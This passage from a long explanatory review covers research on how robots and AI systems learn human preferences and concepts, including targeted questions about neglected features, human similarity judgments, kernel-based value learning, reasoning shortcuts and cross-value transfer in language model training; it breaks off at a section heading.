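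In simulation, this version tended to do better than the one that relied on the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant on only four of nine tasks. Each trained robot was tested on only five scenes, so the results varied a lot. In a study with 12 people, participants found that stating a preference in their own words took less effort and was much less frustrating than editing a list of features, though they thought the two methods worked about equally well. When the preference was personal, such as a favourite food, robots that asked did better than robots that relied on the instruction alone.

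A real robot that had seen someone steer around a drill later steered around a laptop, apparently because it had inferred a preference for avoiding electronics. The researchers intended this, but a person who avoids a drill may be avoiding tools, sharp things, or anything they might trip over. One example isn't enough to tell which, just as one refused tuna salad isn't enough to tell whether someone is avoiding tuna or all fish. The language model chooses among the possibilities based on what people usually mean.

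Both studies are early and used GPT-4. On the real robot, most failures came from software that couldn't name an object it had detected. The models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but they would still have to guess at unusual preferences. More recent work focuses on when a robot should ask and how it should use the answer.

### Finding out what a demonstrator neglected

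A person teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup level and forget about a nearby laptop. Their demonstrations then look like those of someone who doesn't care about laptops. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method called ambiguity-sensitive querying to distinguish forgetting from not caring.

Feature expansive reward learning used one β for a person's choices as a whole. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

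P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

As before, θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and φᵢ is the feature's value, here added up along the path. βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to the feature while demonstrating. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the path. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore can't distinguish someone who cares a lot about the laptop but paid it no attention from someone who paid attention but doesn't care, because the product is zero for both.

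The demonstrations provide a hint about which features to ask about. A feature's value varies little across demonstrations when people control it and more when they don't, so the robot calculates each feature's variance (the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations).

What counts as a large variance differs from one feature to another. To find out, the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when they attended to it and when they didn't. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to every set of features that the person might have neglected:

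P(neglected set | variances) ∝ P(neglected set) × P(variance 1) × P(variance 2) × …

Four features give 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of neglected features. For each set, the probability of a feature's variance comes from the simulated demonstrators who neglected that feature if it is in the set, and from those who attended to it if it isn't.

This example uses invented numbers for two features and three demonstrations. The user tilts the cup by 2, 4 and 6 degrees and passes the laptop at 20, 40 and 60 centimetres, so the variances are 4 and 400. Suppose the simulated demonstrators' average variance in tilt was 4 when they attended to it and 100 when they didn't, and that for distance the averages were 100 and 400 respectively. The researchers found that the variances roughly follow a chi-squared distribution. For three demonstrations, the probability density of an observed variance v is then e^(−v/m)/m,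 where m is the average variance.

For distance, the density is e⁻⁴/100 = 0.00018 if the user attended to the laptop and e⁻¹/400 = 0.00092 if they neglected it, so neglect explains the variance five times as well. For tilt, the densities are 0.092 with attention and 0.0096 without it, so attention explains the variance almost ten times as well. If all four sets start out equally likely, the probabilities are as follows.

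| What the user neglected | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0% |
| Distance to the laptop | 75.5% |
| Tilt of the cup | 1.6% |
| Both | 7.9% |

The robot picks the most likely set, tells the user, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for more demonstrations that focus on this. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it assumes that the user attended to the tilt in the first batch and to the laptop in the second. So it learns the weight on tilt mainly from the first batch and the weight on distance mainly from the second.

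The hint can mislead the robot. If the laptop stood in the same far corner every time, its distance from the cup would hardly vary, and the robot could mistake this for careful attention. High variance can also mean that the person doesn't care about a feature, so the method first has a language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, remove irrelevant features. But GPT-5.2 judged what a typical person would consider necessary, so the robot might never ask a user about an unusual worry, such as keeping coffee away from the fruit bowl. The researchers suggest that a robot could first name the features it is unsure of and ask whether they matter.

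The method also needs a list of candidate features from the start. It can discover that a user neglected the laptop only if a person or language model has already put the laptop on that list. In the tuna example, it couldn't help a planner that has only "tuna" and "animal", though it could help one that has a feature for fish when it's unclear whether the user was thinking about fish when choosing.

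### What the question achieved

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two of the four relevant features, then gave as many as five more. When the robot asked about the features it had identified, it usually learned the reward faster than when it asked about random ones, and it came close to matching a robot that knew which features the user had neglected. This was still true when the researchers added four irrelevant features, such as the distance to a fork.

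In the study with people, 12 participants corrected a real robot arm that had learned from flawed demonstrations. The researchers told them all four aims of the task so that everyone would care about all of them. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance in one condition, first showed what it would do in another, and named the feature it was unsure of in the third. In every condition, each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two features. Naming the feature raised the robot's reward by 0.021 on average, while the reward fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its plan. These changes are small, since 1 on this scale is the difference between the best and worst paths in the test set.

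Most of the difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers ignored the question and treated all the demonstrations alike, the reward fell by 0.017 even for people who had heard the feature's name. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The question seems to help mainly by indicating to the robot what the person was attending to. The researchers always gave the robot the neglected feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find that feature by itself.

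Naming a feature didn't make the work noticeably easier. Participants spent about 17 seconds moving the arm in each demonstration, much the same as when the robot gave no guidance, and their workload ratings hardly differed. Five people preferred the robot that named a feature, five preferred the one that showed its plan, and two preferred no guidance. Some liked that the plan gave them a concrete path to fix, but after watching it, participants often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong.

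People also understood "distance to the laptop" in two ways. Some thought they were being asked to show the robot a safe working distance, and brought the cup closer than they otherwise would have. Others moved it as far away as they could. The question didn't make clear whether more distance was always better, even though everyone knew what a laptop was and agreed with the robot on how to measure the distance.

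### Asking for a choice instead of a demonstration

Later in 2026, the same team's *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two paths and the user picks one. The robot keeps what it has learned about features the user attended to, discards what it had inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of paths it expects to be most informative. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, the two paths tend to differ in those.

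In simulation, this approach beat a standard method of choosing comparisons by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a task where the user had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. Another 12 people answered ten questions per task. The robot learned more when it started from the corrected beliefs, and still more when it also told people which feature to focus on. Naming the feature made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't significantly prefer it.

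Comparisons also take less physical effort. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, while the people who guided the arm in the earlier study rated it at 31.7. The two groups were different people, and their overall workload did not differ significantly. There is no good evidence that choosing between paths takes less thought than guiding the arm.

Asking about only one feature doesn't show how a person would trade it against others. If someone compares two paths only by their distance from the laptop, the robot learns that they want more distance but not how much tilt they would accept to get it. In simulation, when the user had neglected only one feature, the advantage of naming a feature faded or reversed after more questions. Some participants noticed the problem and wanted to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the question as the robot becomes more certain,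 but they haven't tested this. A meal planner could do the same by first asking about fish and later offering real menus that make the person weigh fish against price and cooking time.

Another recent approach asks people for their reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare the paths of a simulated off-road vehicle and tick reasons such as "shorter path" or "safe clearance". They collected 350 comparisons and trained one network to predict both the choices and the reasons. Adding the learned reward raised the share of runs in which the vehicle reached its goal without a collision from 67.5% to 77.5%. This gain reflects learning from the choices and reasons together, so it doesn't show how much the reasons added. Ticking a box takes little effort, but the researchers wrote the list, so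 people can't give a reason that isn't on it.

### The level at which each method asks

Robotics researchers rarely discuss their wording in terms of basic and superordinate categories, but each method requires choosing a level of abstraction. The classifications below are approximate, because Rosch's team didn't test most of these words.

| Method | Example of what it asks about or receives | Level |
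|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | A movement away from the laptop | One measurable quantity, which the person chooses |
| Language-guided abstraction | "Bowl", "pan", "dark red" | Mostly basic for objects, narrower for colours |
| Preference-conditioned version | "Avoid electronics" | Often superordinate, unless the user answers in other words |
| Targeted demonstrations and comparisons | "Distance to the laptop" | One particular object, with an everyday name |
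| Reason tags | "Safe clearance" | A general quality of the whole path |

Language-guided abstraction is the most flexible, because the user and the system can work at different levels. In one test, Peng and colleagues trained robots on instructions that named a single food, such as a tomato or an apple, and then gave them the instruction "Bring me a fruit." The language model translated the broad word into the particular objects on the table. It could do the same for "something to drink water out of", a goal-derived category that ordinary taxonomies don't include. The translation can still differ from what the user meant. For example, someone who asks for a fruit probably doesn't want a tomato, even though a tomato is botanically a fruit.

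None of these studies tests whether basic-level wording works better than broader or narrower wording. Merker and colleagues' study of neglected features happened to use words at two levels. Participants were told to keep the cup away from "electronics", but the robot asked about "the laptop". Everyone heard both words, so the results can't show whether either one led to better demonstrations. The case for basic-level questions still rests on the experiments on naming and recognition, which didn't involve teaching a machine.

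Researchers could test this directly with a small change to the existing set-up. The robot could ask one group about "the laptop", a second about "electronics" and a third about "the silver laptop". The researchers could then put a phone on the table. If the first group's robots went too close to the phone and the second group's kept clear, the robots would have learned a more useful concept from the broader word, provided that people did want the phone protected. The test should also vary whether the robot asks how to "handle" the distance or how close is too close, because the confusion over the laptop suggests that the rest of the question may matter more than the noun.

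## Training a system on human judgments of similarity

Most of the methods so far need somebody to put a concept into words, but people can understand the same words differently, as they did with "distance to the laptop", and some concepts may not have a name. A user who dislikes "heavy" dishes might struggle to explain what makes a dish heavy, but could easily say which of three dishes is least like the other two. A designer can collect many of these judgments and adjust the system's representation until it matches them. Nobody has to name a feature, but the resulting representation is harder to inspect than a list of named features.

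### What an odd-one-out answer tells a system

Cognitive scientists often measure similarity with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three things and picks the one least like the others, which also identifies the two most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where people and vision models both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

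Such answers contain information that the alignment measure ψ does not capture. In the tuna example, ψ gave the same score to the overlapping and non-overlapping features, but which dishes are alike depends on the coding. The table gives the squared distance between each pair of dishes, which is the number of features on which they differ.

| Pair | Overlapping features (tuna, fish, animal) | Non-overlapping features (tuna, other fish, other animals) |
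|---|---|---|
| Tuna and salmon | 1 | 2 |
| Tuna and beans | 3 | 1 |
| Salmon and beans | 2 | 1 |

If a user sees all three dishes and picks the beans as the odd one out, only the overlapping features agree with that choice. With the non-overlapping features, tuna is closer to beans than to salmon, which is why the planner carried none of the dislike of tuna over to salmon. The user's answer suggests how much evidence about tuna should affect the planner's guess about salmon, though it doesn't reveal whether this user likes salmon.

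### Similarity queries for robots

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, used this kind of question to teach a robot. A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. A neural network φ turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and training reduces

loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

d is the squared distance between two lists. A and P are the movements the person grouped together, N is the odd one out, and α is a safety margin. If d(A, P) is 4, d(A, N) is 3 and α is 1, the loss is 2. Training moves A and P closer together and N away from A until d(A, N) is at least 1 more than d(A, P). The full loss adds the same expression with A and P swapped, because the person didn't single out either one.

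People who want opposite things can give the same answers to questions about similarity. Someone with a full mug of coffee wants the robot to keep it away from a laptop, while someone with a small espresso may want it near the laptop to leave the rest of the table free. Both can agree that two movements passing over the laptop are alike. The robot can therefore learn one representation from everybody and then fit a separate reward function to each person's choices.

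In simulation, the researchers knew the four features that mattered, such as the arm's height above the table. With up to 1,000 similarity queries, the learned representation predicted those features better than the alternatives did, and rewards built on it generalized better. With only 100 queries, the method had no advantage on the more realistic of the two tasks. Networks first trained on preference comparisons often did worse than a network with random, untrained weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned coincidental features, and that starting with the wrong bias is worse than having none.

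Ten people then answered 100 similarity queries and 100 preference queries each. The researchers pooled the similarity answers to train one shared representation, which predicted the two relevant features with about half the error of a random network. It also predicted individuals' preferences better than the random network did, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. When the researchers left one person's similarity answers out of training, the representation predicted that person's preferences almost as well.

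The last result doesn't show that people left to themselves would have agreed, because the researchers had told all ten participants which two features to consider. They acknowledge that this almost "engineered" the participants' representations. The result therefore gives designers only limited support for reusing one group's answers for new users. Some participants also found it hard to choose when two movements matched in height but differed in distance from the laptop. To answer, they had to decide which feature mattered more, and that decision may depend on what they want.

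### Learning similarity from preferences

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) have a person rank three videos of a robot from best to worst, and assume that the best video is more similar to the middle one than to the worst. They use these rankings only to retrain the robot's vision, so that it represents videos the person likes as similar. The robot then earns a higher reward the more closely the video of its own behavior matches a demonstration the person liked.

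A simulated arm trained with the new method on 150 rankings from a simulated person succeeded in pushing objects together in about 70% of attempts. The other methods, including one that learned a reward directly from the same rankings, rarely exceeded 10%. With only 25 rankings, the new method reached about 45%.

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a later version on a real robot arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. They collected 20 rankings per task from real people and used the resulting reward to generate 200 more. The share of tests in which the arm behaved as the user wanted rose from 0.2 to 0.8 for picking up a cup by its handle, from 0.4 to 0.7 for lifting a bag of crisps without crushing them, and from 0.2 to 0.5 for placing a fork in a bowl. Training on 100 hand-labelled rankings gave 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 on the same three tasks. Each score comes from only 15 tests,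 so the small differences between the two methods mean little.

Rankings are efficient because they provide information about concepts and preferences at once, but this makes the representation less reusable. Suppose a diner ranks grilled salmon first, mushroom risotto second and undercooked salmon third. The method would place the grilled salmon closer to the risotto than to the other salmon. That helps to predict what this diner will order, but it would mislead a planner serving someone allergic to fish. Tian and colleagues showed that a learned reward can transfer to a different robot, but they kept the preference the same. A designer who expects many users with different tastes has more reason to ask about similarity directly.

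### Turning a few million judgments into more

A large vision model needs far more judgments than ten volunteers can give. The biggest public collection, THINGS, contains 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people, but it covers only 1,854 images. Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model trained directly on so few images quickly memorises them and loses much of what it could do before. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step way round this problem, called AligNet.

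1. The researchers took a strong vision model and trained only one small layer on top of it to predict the THINGS answers. They call the result the teacher. Its agreement with people's choices rose from 44% to 62%, where guessing would give 33% and people's own inconsistency limits any model to about 67%.
2. The teacher then judged 10 million new triplets drawn from more than a million photographs. Two photographs in each triplet came from one cluster of similar images and the third came from another.
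3. Finally, the researchers retrained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for straying too far from their original settings.

The teacher gives a probability to each pair instead of just naming the odd one out. If S is the similarity it computes for a pair, then

P(i and j are the most alike) = e^S(i,j) / [e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k)]

If the three pairs have similarities of 3, 1 and 0, they get probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. A student that learns these probabilities also learns which cases are close. After training, the students' uncertainty about broad categories correlated at about 0.5 with how long people took to answer, up from less than 0.2 before.

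### The largest gap was between broad categories

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected another set of answers, called Levels, from 473 people to find out where models and people disagree. Its coarse triplets show images from three different categories, its fine triplets show three images from one category, and its boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the range across models, and its last column shows how often one person's choice matched the majority of the others who saw the same triplet.

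| Kind of triplet | Agreement with people before | Agreement after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score higher than people do because it only has to predict the most common answer, while an individual sometimes gives an unusual one.

Before retraining, the worst model did barely better than guessing on the coarse triplets. The best models already agreed with the majority more often than people did on the boundary triplets, which come closest to testing everyday categories. The models' main weakness was therefore in relating broad categories, rather than at the basic level. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their texture, colour or background, and retraining moved them towards other animals. Retraining generally moved images from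 the same basic category closer together, moved images that shared only a superordinate category somewhat closer, and moved the rest apart.

Part of the large gain on coarse triplets probably comes from the training data. The teacher model was trained on THINGS answers, which were also about three different kinds of object, so the coarse test was the one most like its training data. This similarity doesn't explain why the models did so badly beforehand. They had learned to tell categories apart, to match images with text, or to find patterns in images alone, and none of these tasks directly required them to place a lizard nearer to a cow than to a leaf.

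The retrained models also did better at ordinary vision tasks. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models learned each category from a single labelled image, and one model's score on a set of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold. All of them improved on tests where the new images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as different breeds of dog. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because vision models misclassify them.

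These gains matter for a planner that recognises food from photographs, since a model that puts salmon near other animal foods can more easily learn what a vegetarian avoids. But Muttenthaler and colleagues did not collect participants' preferences or train any model to learn a reward function. Two Google models that handle both text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched people's judgments less closely than the retrained models did. Both are now old, so a designer would have to repeat the test on current models.

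### From similarity to values

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a system is better at learning what people value when its measure of similarity is more human-like. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 for morality, and other groups of 20 rated them for nine more qualities, including fairness, honesty and enjoyability. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, giving more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

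The researchers also obtained similarity scores from 20 language models for every pair of actions. They used each model's scores as the kernel of a simple learning program, which works much like an exemplar model. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of it. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

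The next table shows how well a language model's agreement with people about similarity predicted the program's average reward on the held-out actions. "Old" actions are those the program had tried.

| Quality | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement on old pairs | Agreement on old–new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
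| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten qualities, the program did better on new actions when its similarities were more like people's. For difficulty, Wynn and colleagues describe the effect as not statistically significant, and they suspect this is because what counts as difficult depends on each person's abilities. The next weakest result was for enjoyability, which probably varies between people for similar reasons and is the closest of the ten to a taste in food. A designer should therefore be cautious about applying the strong result for morality to a meal planner.

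Correlations across language models don't establish that similarity itself made the difference, since the better models may differ in other ways. To test this, the researchers gradually blended each model's similarity scores with people's, and every model performed better as the blend became more human. When they instead corrupted a perfect set of similarities in a simulation, performance fell, and past a certain point the program did worse than one that ignored similarity altogether. This fits the robot result, in which misleading features were worse than random ones.

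Human similarity ratings may have helped partly because they already contained moral judgments. People might call stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi similar because both are wrong. To check that human similarity doesn't help with every task, the researchers replaced morality with a meaningless reward, the number of characters in each description, and built a matching set of similarities from text length. During learning, the program earned more of this reward with length-based similarity than with human similarity (80 against 70). On the held-out actions it earned slightly less (44 against 48), which the researchers attribute to length-based similarity being sensitive to how they divided the actions. For morality, the program did clearly better with human similarity, both during learning (80 against 44) and afterwards (71 against 52). The control shows that an arbitrary similarity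 is a poor basis for learning morality, but it is less convincing evidence that human similarity is a poor basis for learning about length.

The evidence is also mixed on whether human-like similarity judgments make learning safer. While learning, better-aligned programs chose slightly more actions that people rated below 50 for morality, compassion, integrity or loyalty. According to Wynn and colleagues, most of these actions scored just below 50, and the programs chose far fewer of the really bad ones.

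When nine chat models played the game directly, they almost never chose an immoral action, and how closely their similarity judgments matched people's had a correlation of only 0.1 with their reward. They had presumably learned what most people consider immoral before the game began. A current chat model would also know what most people like to eat, so judging similarity as people do is more likely to help it with an individual's unusual tastes. The study didn't test this.

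### Why mistakes about new cases cost more

In the table, agreement about how old actions relate to new ones predicted success better than agreement about the old actions alone. Wynn and colleagues had expected this from the formula for the program's predictions:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the ratings of the old cases, K holds the similarities among them, and K* holds the similarities between old and new cases. Consider two refused tuna dishes, each rated −2, and a new salmon dish. If the tuna dishes have a similarity of p to each other and g to the salmon, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself, the formula becomes

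ŷ = g × (−2 − 2) / (1 + p)

With g at 0.8 and p at 0.6, the predicted rating for salmon is −2. A system that underestimates g by 0.2 predicts −1.5, an error of 0.5. Underestimating p by 0.2 instead gives −2.29, an error of 0.29, and overestimating p by 0.2 gives an error of 0.22.

This is because g controls how much the old evidence counts toward the new dish. An error in p affects only whether the planner treats the second tuna refusal as new information or as a repetition of the first. The experimental results fit the theory, but chance differences in the ratings may also have weakened the second set of correlations, since there were only 300 pairs of old actions, compared with 625 old–new pairs.

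A designer who can ask only a limited number of similarity questions should therefore use most of them to compare dishes the user has judged with dishes the planner may offer next. For example, asking whether tuna salad is more like grilled salmon or chicken curry is more useful than asking the user to compare three tuna dishes they have already refused.

### How similarity reduces the number of examples

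An earlier paper by two of the same researchers explains why shared similarities should speed up learning in general. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who describes an unfamiliar object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a cat or to a bus?" The student interprets each answer using its own similarities, and a proportion ε of the answers are the reverse of what would be true for the student. The number of questions needed grows at least in proportion to

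d log(n) / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)]

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation and n is the number of objects that both already know. The expression in square brackets is the information in each answer, which is one bit when teacher and student agree perfectly. If they disagree 10% of the time, the student needs about 1.9 times as many questions, and at 20% it needs 3.6 times as many. At 50% the answers carry no information and no number of questions is enough.

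The formula predicts that learning gets easier once disagreement passes 50%. A student who knows that 90% of the answers are reversed can flip them all and do as well as one who disagrees 10% of the time. Performance should therefore follow a U shape, with the worst results at intermediate alignment.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this pattern in 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models most aligned with these judgments were by far the best at learning from a few examples, and the least aligned tended to do better than those in the middle. On photographs that most models misclassify, the five most aligned models were right 60% of the time, the five in the middle 10% and the five least aligned 31%. Alignment explained about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from one example. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing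 and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked least like the images in the similarity judgments.

The theory may not explain the U shape. It predicts the worst results at 50% disagreement, but the researchers tested for a U centred on their models' average alignment, whatever that was. Models with the same design also tended to cluster. One family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the good results at low alignment might reflect some other feature of its design.

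Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that where high alignment is impractical, it may be better to avoid alignment altogether. This advice is reasonable for labelling photographs but probably bad for learning preferences. A planner could benefit from very low alignment only if it got nearly every similarity relation backwards and detected this. In practice, it is more likely to get some relations right and others wrong without detecting which are wrong.

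### Whose similarity

All of these larger studies combined many people's answers. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that the average may not represent any of those people. Suppose half of a planner's users group salmon with tuna because both are fish, and the other half group it with chicken because both make a hot main course. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first half rate salmon's similarity to a tuna salad at 0.9 and the second half rate it at 0.3. The average is 0.6, so when someone refuses the tuna salad, the planner will infer too little dislike of salmon if they are in the first half and too much if they are in the second.

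People disagree about categories as well as similarities. In *Natural Categories*, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) asked people whether various things belonged to particular categories, and later asked them again. Almost everyone agreed about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture. On borderline cases, people disagreed with one another and changed their own answers about 22% of the time, so a system that had memorised their first answers would have been wrong about that share of their later ones.

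Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of a concept that people hold. They collected similarity judgments about animals and American politicians, grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern, and estimated how many groups a larger sample would contain. They concluded that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty versions of its meaning. People also greatly overestimated how many others shared their own version. A user who tells a planner "nothing like tuna" may therefore see no need to explain what "like" means.

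Training a separate model for each person should help if people hold stable but different concepts. If individuals are inconsistent, each model will partly fit answers that its user would not repeat. The Levels data can't be used to tell which is the case, because nobody judged the same triplet twice, so the 62% agreement on coarse triplets may reflect either differences between people or inconsistency within them. A designer can find out by asking users a few of the same questions again some weeks later. If a user reliably repeats an answer that differs from the majority's, the planner should learn that user's version of the concept.

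### Starting from an average and adjusting it

A fully personal set of similarities would take too long to collect. Each participant in the study of values rated 140 pairs of actions, and one person would need almost nine such surveys to cover all 1,225 pairs of the 50 actions. A menu can easily have more than 50 items.

An average of people's similarity judgments is a reasonable starting point even for people who disagree with parts of it, because a representation doesn't have to match a person exactly to be an improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested people on cases where a retrained model and a comparison model gave different answers. Every participant agreed more often with the retrained model, while the comparison model relied more on superficial features of style.

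The easier way for the planner to adapt is to keep the shared representation and learn only a personal reward function, as Bobu and colleagues did. This is enough when users agree about which dishes are alike and differ only in which they want. If they disagree about similarity, the planner can also adjust how much each feature counts. With 20 features, it would estimate 20 personal weights instead of 1,225 similarities. A keen angler might give more weight to the species of fish, and a parent in a hurry might give more to cooking time.

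Another option is to keep several shared versions and work out which one fits the user. In principle, five yes-or-no questions can identify one of thirty versions, because 2⁵ is 32, but inconsistent answers would make more questions necessary. The best questions are those on which the versions disagree. Asking whether salmon is more like tuna salad or roast chicken would separate the two groups in the example above, but asking whether a tapir or a cake is more like a sheep would not. Someone may also share their version of "fish" with their neighbours and their version of "snack" with their colleagues, so the planner would have to choose a version for each concept.

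The question also needs to specify the purpose of the comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their models don't account for context. People asked which foods are alike are unlikely to group tuna with soft cheese unless the question mentions pregnancy. The planner could ask, "Which two of these would you be most likely to swap for each other on a weekday evening?" The answers would be more useful for planning weekday dinners but less useful for other purposes or other users, because they would partly reflect what this user likes.

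## Testing whether learned values generalize as intended

A planner that predicts every past refusal of tuna may still be wrong about salmon. The designer has to test the planner on cases where the possible explanations of those refusals lead to different answers, then ask users which answer they intended.

### High scores with the wrong concepts

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes a small example in which a system learns to tell whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd or even. The designer expects it to recognise the digits and add them. But the answer depends only on whether each digit is odd or even, so the system can get every answer right without being able to tell a 3 from a 7. The same paper mentions that driving systems can confuse "pedestrian" with "red light". A car should stop for both, so the confusion may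 not affect an ordinary test drive, but it would matter in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights.

A programmer names one part of a system "pedestrian" and expects it to detect pedestrians. Training rewards only correct decisions, so that part may learn to detect something else. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut.

Language models can also use the right word without having the whole concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models defined concepts almost perfectly but struggled to apply them. GPT-4o explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, then failed to apply its own explanation. A person who defines a concept well usually understands it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even so,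 asking a planner to define "fish" is a poor way to find out which dishes it will withhold.

### Wrong spatial concepts in video games

In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) looked directly at what an agent's concepts covered. They trained agents to play Atari games using written rules such as "go right if you are left of a ladder". The agents received the rules but had to learn what "left of a ladder" means. In Kangaroo, the player climbs from platform to platform to reach a child at the top, so the useful meaning is "left of a ladder and on the same platform". A language model supplied a generic definition, and training rewarded each agent for earning points and for staying close to that definition.

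In a simplified game without enemies, the best of these agents averaged 3,625 points, compared with 3,683 for an agent with concepts handwritten by experts. Agents that used the language model's definitions unchanged averaged about 1,000, and agents that learned their concepts from points alone averaged 1,280. The agents also reached the child more often as their concepts moved away from the generic definitions. A close match to the dictionary meaning is therefore no better a test of a concept than a high score.

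Shindo and colleagues then mapped where each learned concept was active. Some agents that earned reasonable scores had systematically wrong concepts. Their "left of a ladder" was active for a player near an unrelated ladder on another platform. Their "on a ladder" was more active on the top platform even when the relevant ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned so many points. Shindo and colleagues show examples of these mistakes but don't count them. They found that the mistakes typically arise when training gives too little weight to the generic definition.

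In the full game with enemies, an agent with learned concepts earned the most points, 8,155 per game, but reached the child only 0.79 times, compared with 3.48 times for the agent with handwritten concepts. In Seaquest, a game about rescuing divers, the agent with handwritten concepts earned the most points (4,706) but never completed a rescue, while an agent with learned concepts averaged about one rescue. Since even an agent with concepts written by experts can score high while reaching few goals, that result doesn't prove that the concepts are wrong. The maps are better evidence, and the nearest equivalent for a meal planner is to have it score every dish on the menu for "fish" and read through the list.

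### What else changes when a model learns one value

Researchers can measure what else changes when a model learns a value such as honesty. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. They chose these from a list of 211, keeping values that a reader could recognise in a single reply and whose opposite a model would be willing to write. The 66 include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and fixing only the code that the user asked about.

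The researchers used two methods to train four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. Direct preference optimization used 4,000 pairs of replies per value and made the better reply in each pair more likely. The other method trained the model to imitate 5,000 sample conversations. Public data contained enough pairs for only 49 of the values, so the main comparison covers 392 trained models (4 × 2 × 49).

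They tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. An AI judge scored how well each reply followed a given value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a be a model's average score on value v₂ before training, and a′ its score after training on a different value, v₁. The transfer from v₁ to v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if the score falls

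Suppose a model scores 0.60 on correcting bad advice. If training it on honest creative feedback raises this to 0.70, the training has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1, so G = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, so G = −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25.

For one 8-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs, G averaged 0.33 for the value the researchers were training. The other values moved up or down by 0.18 on average, more than half as much as the trained value, and the lowest G was −0.79. Some of that movement must be chance, but most of it probably isn't, because much the same values moved together in all eight combinations of model and method, with an average correlation of 0.76.

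### Predicting the side effects

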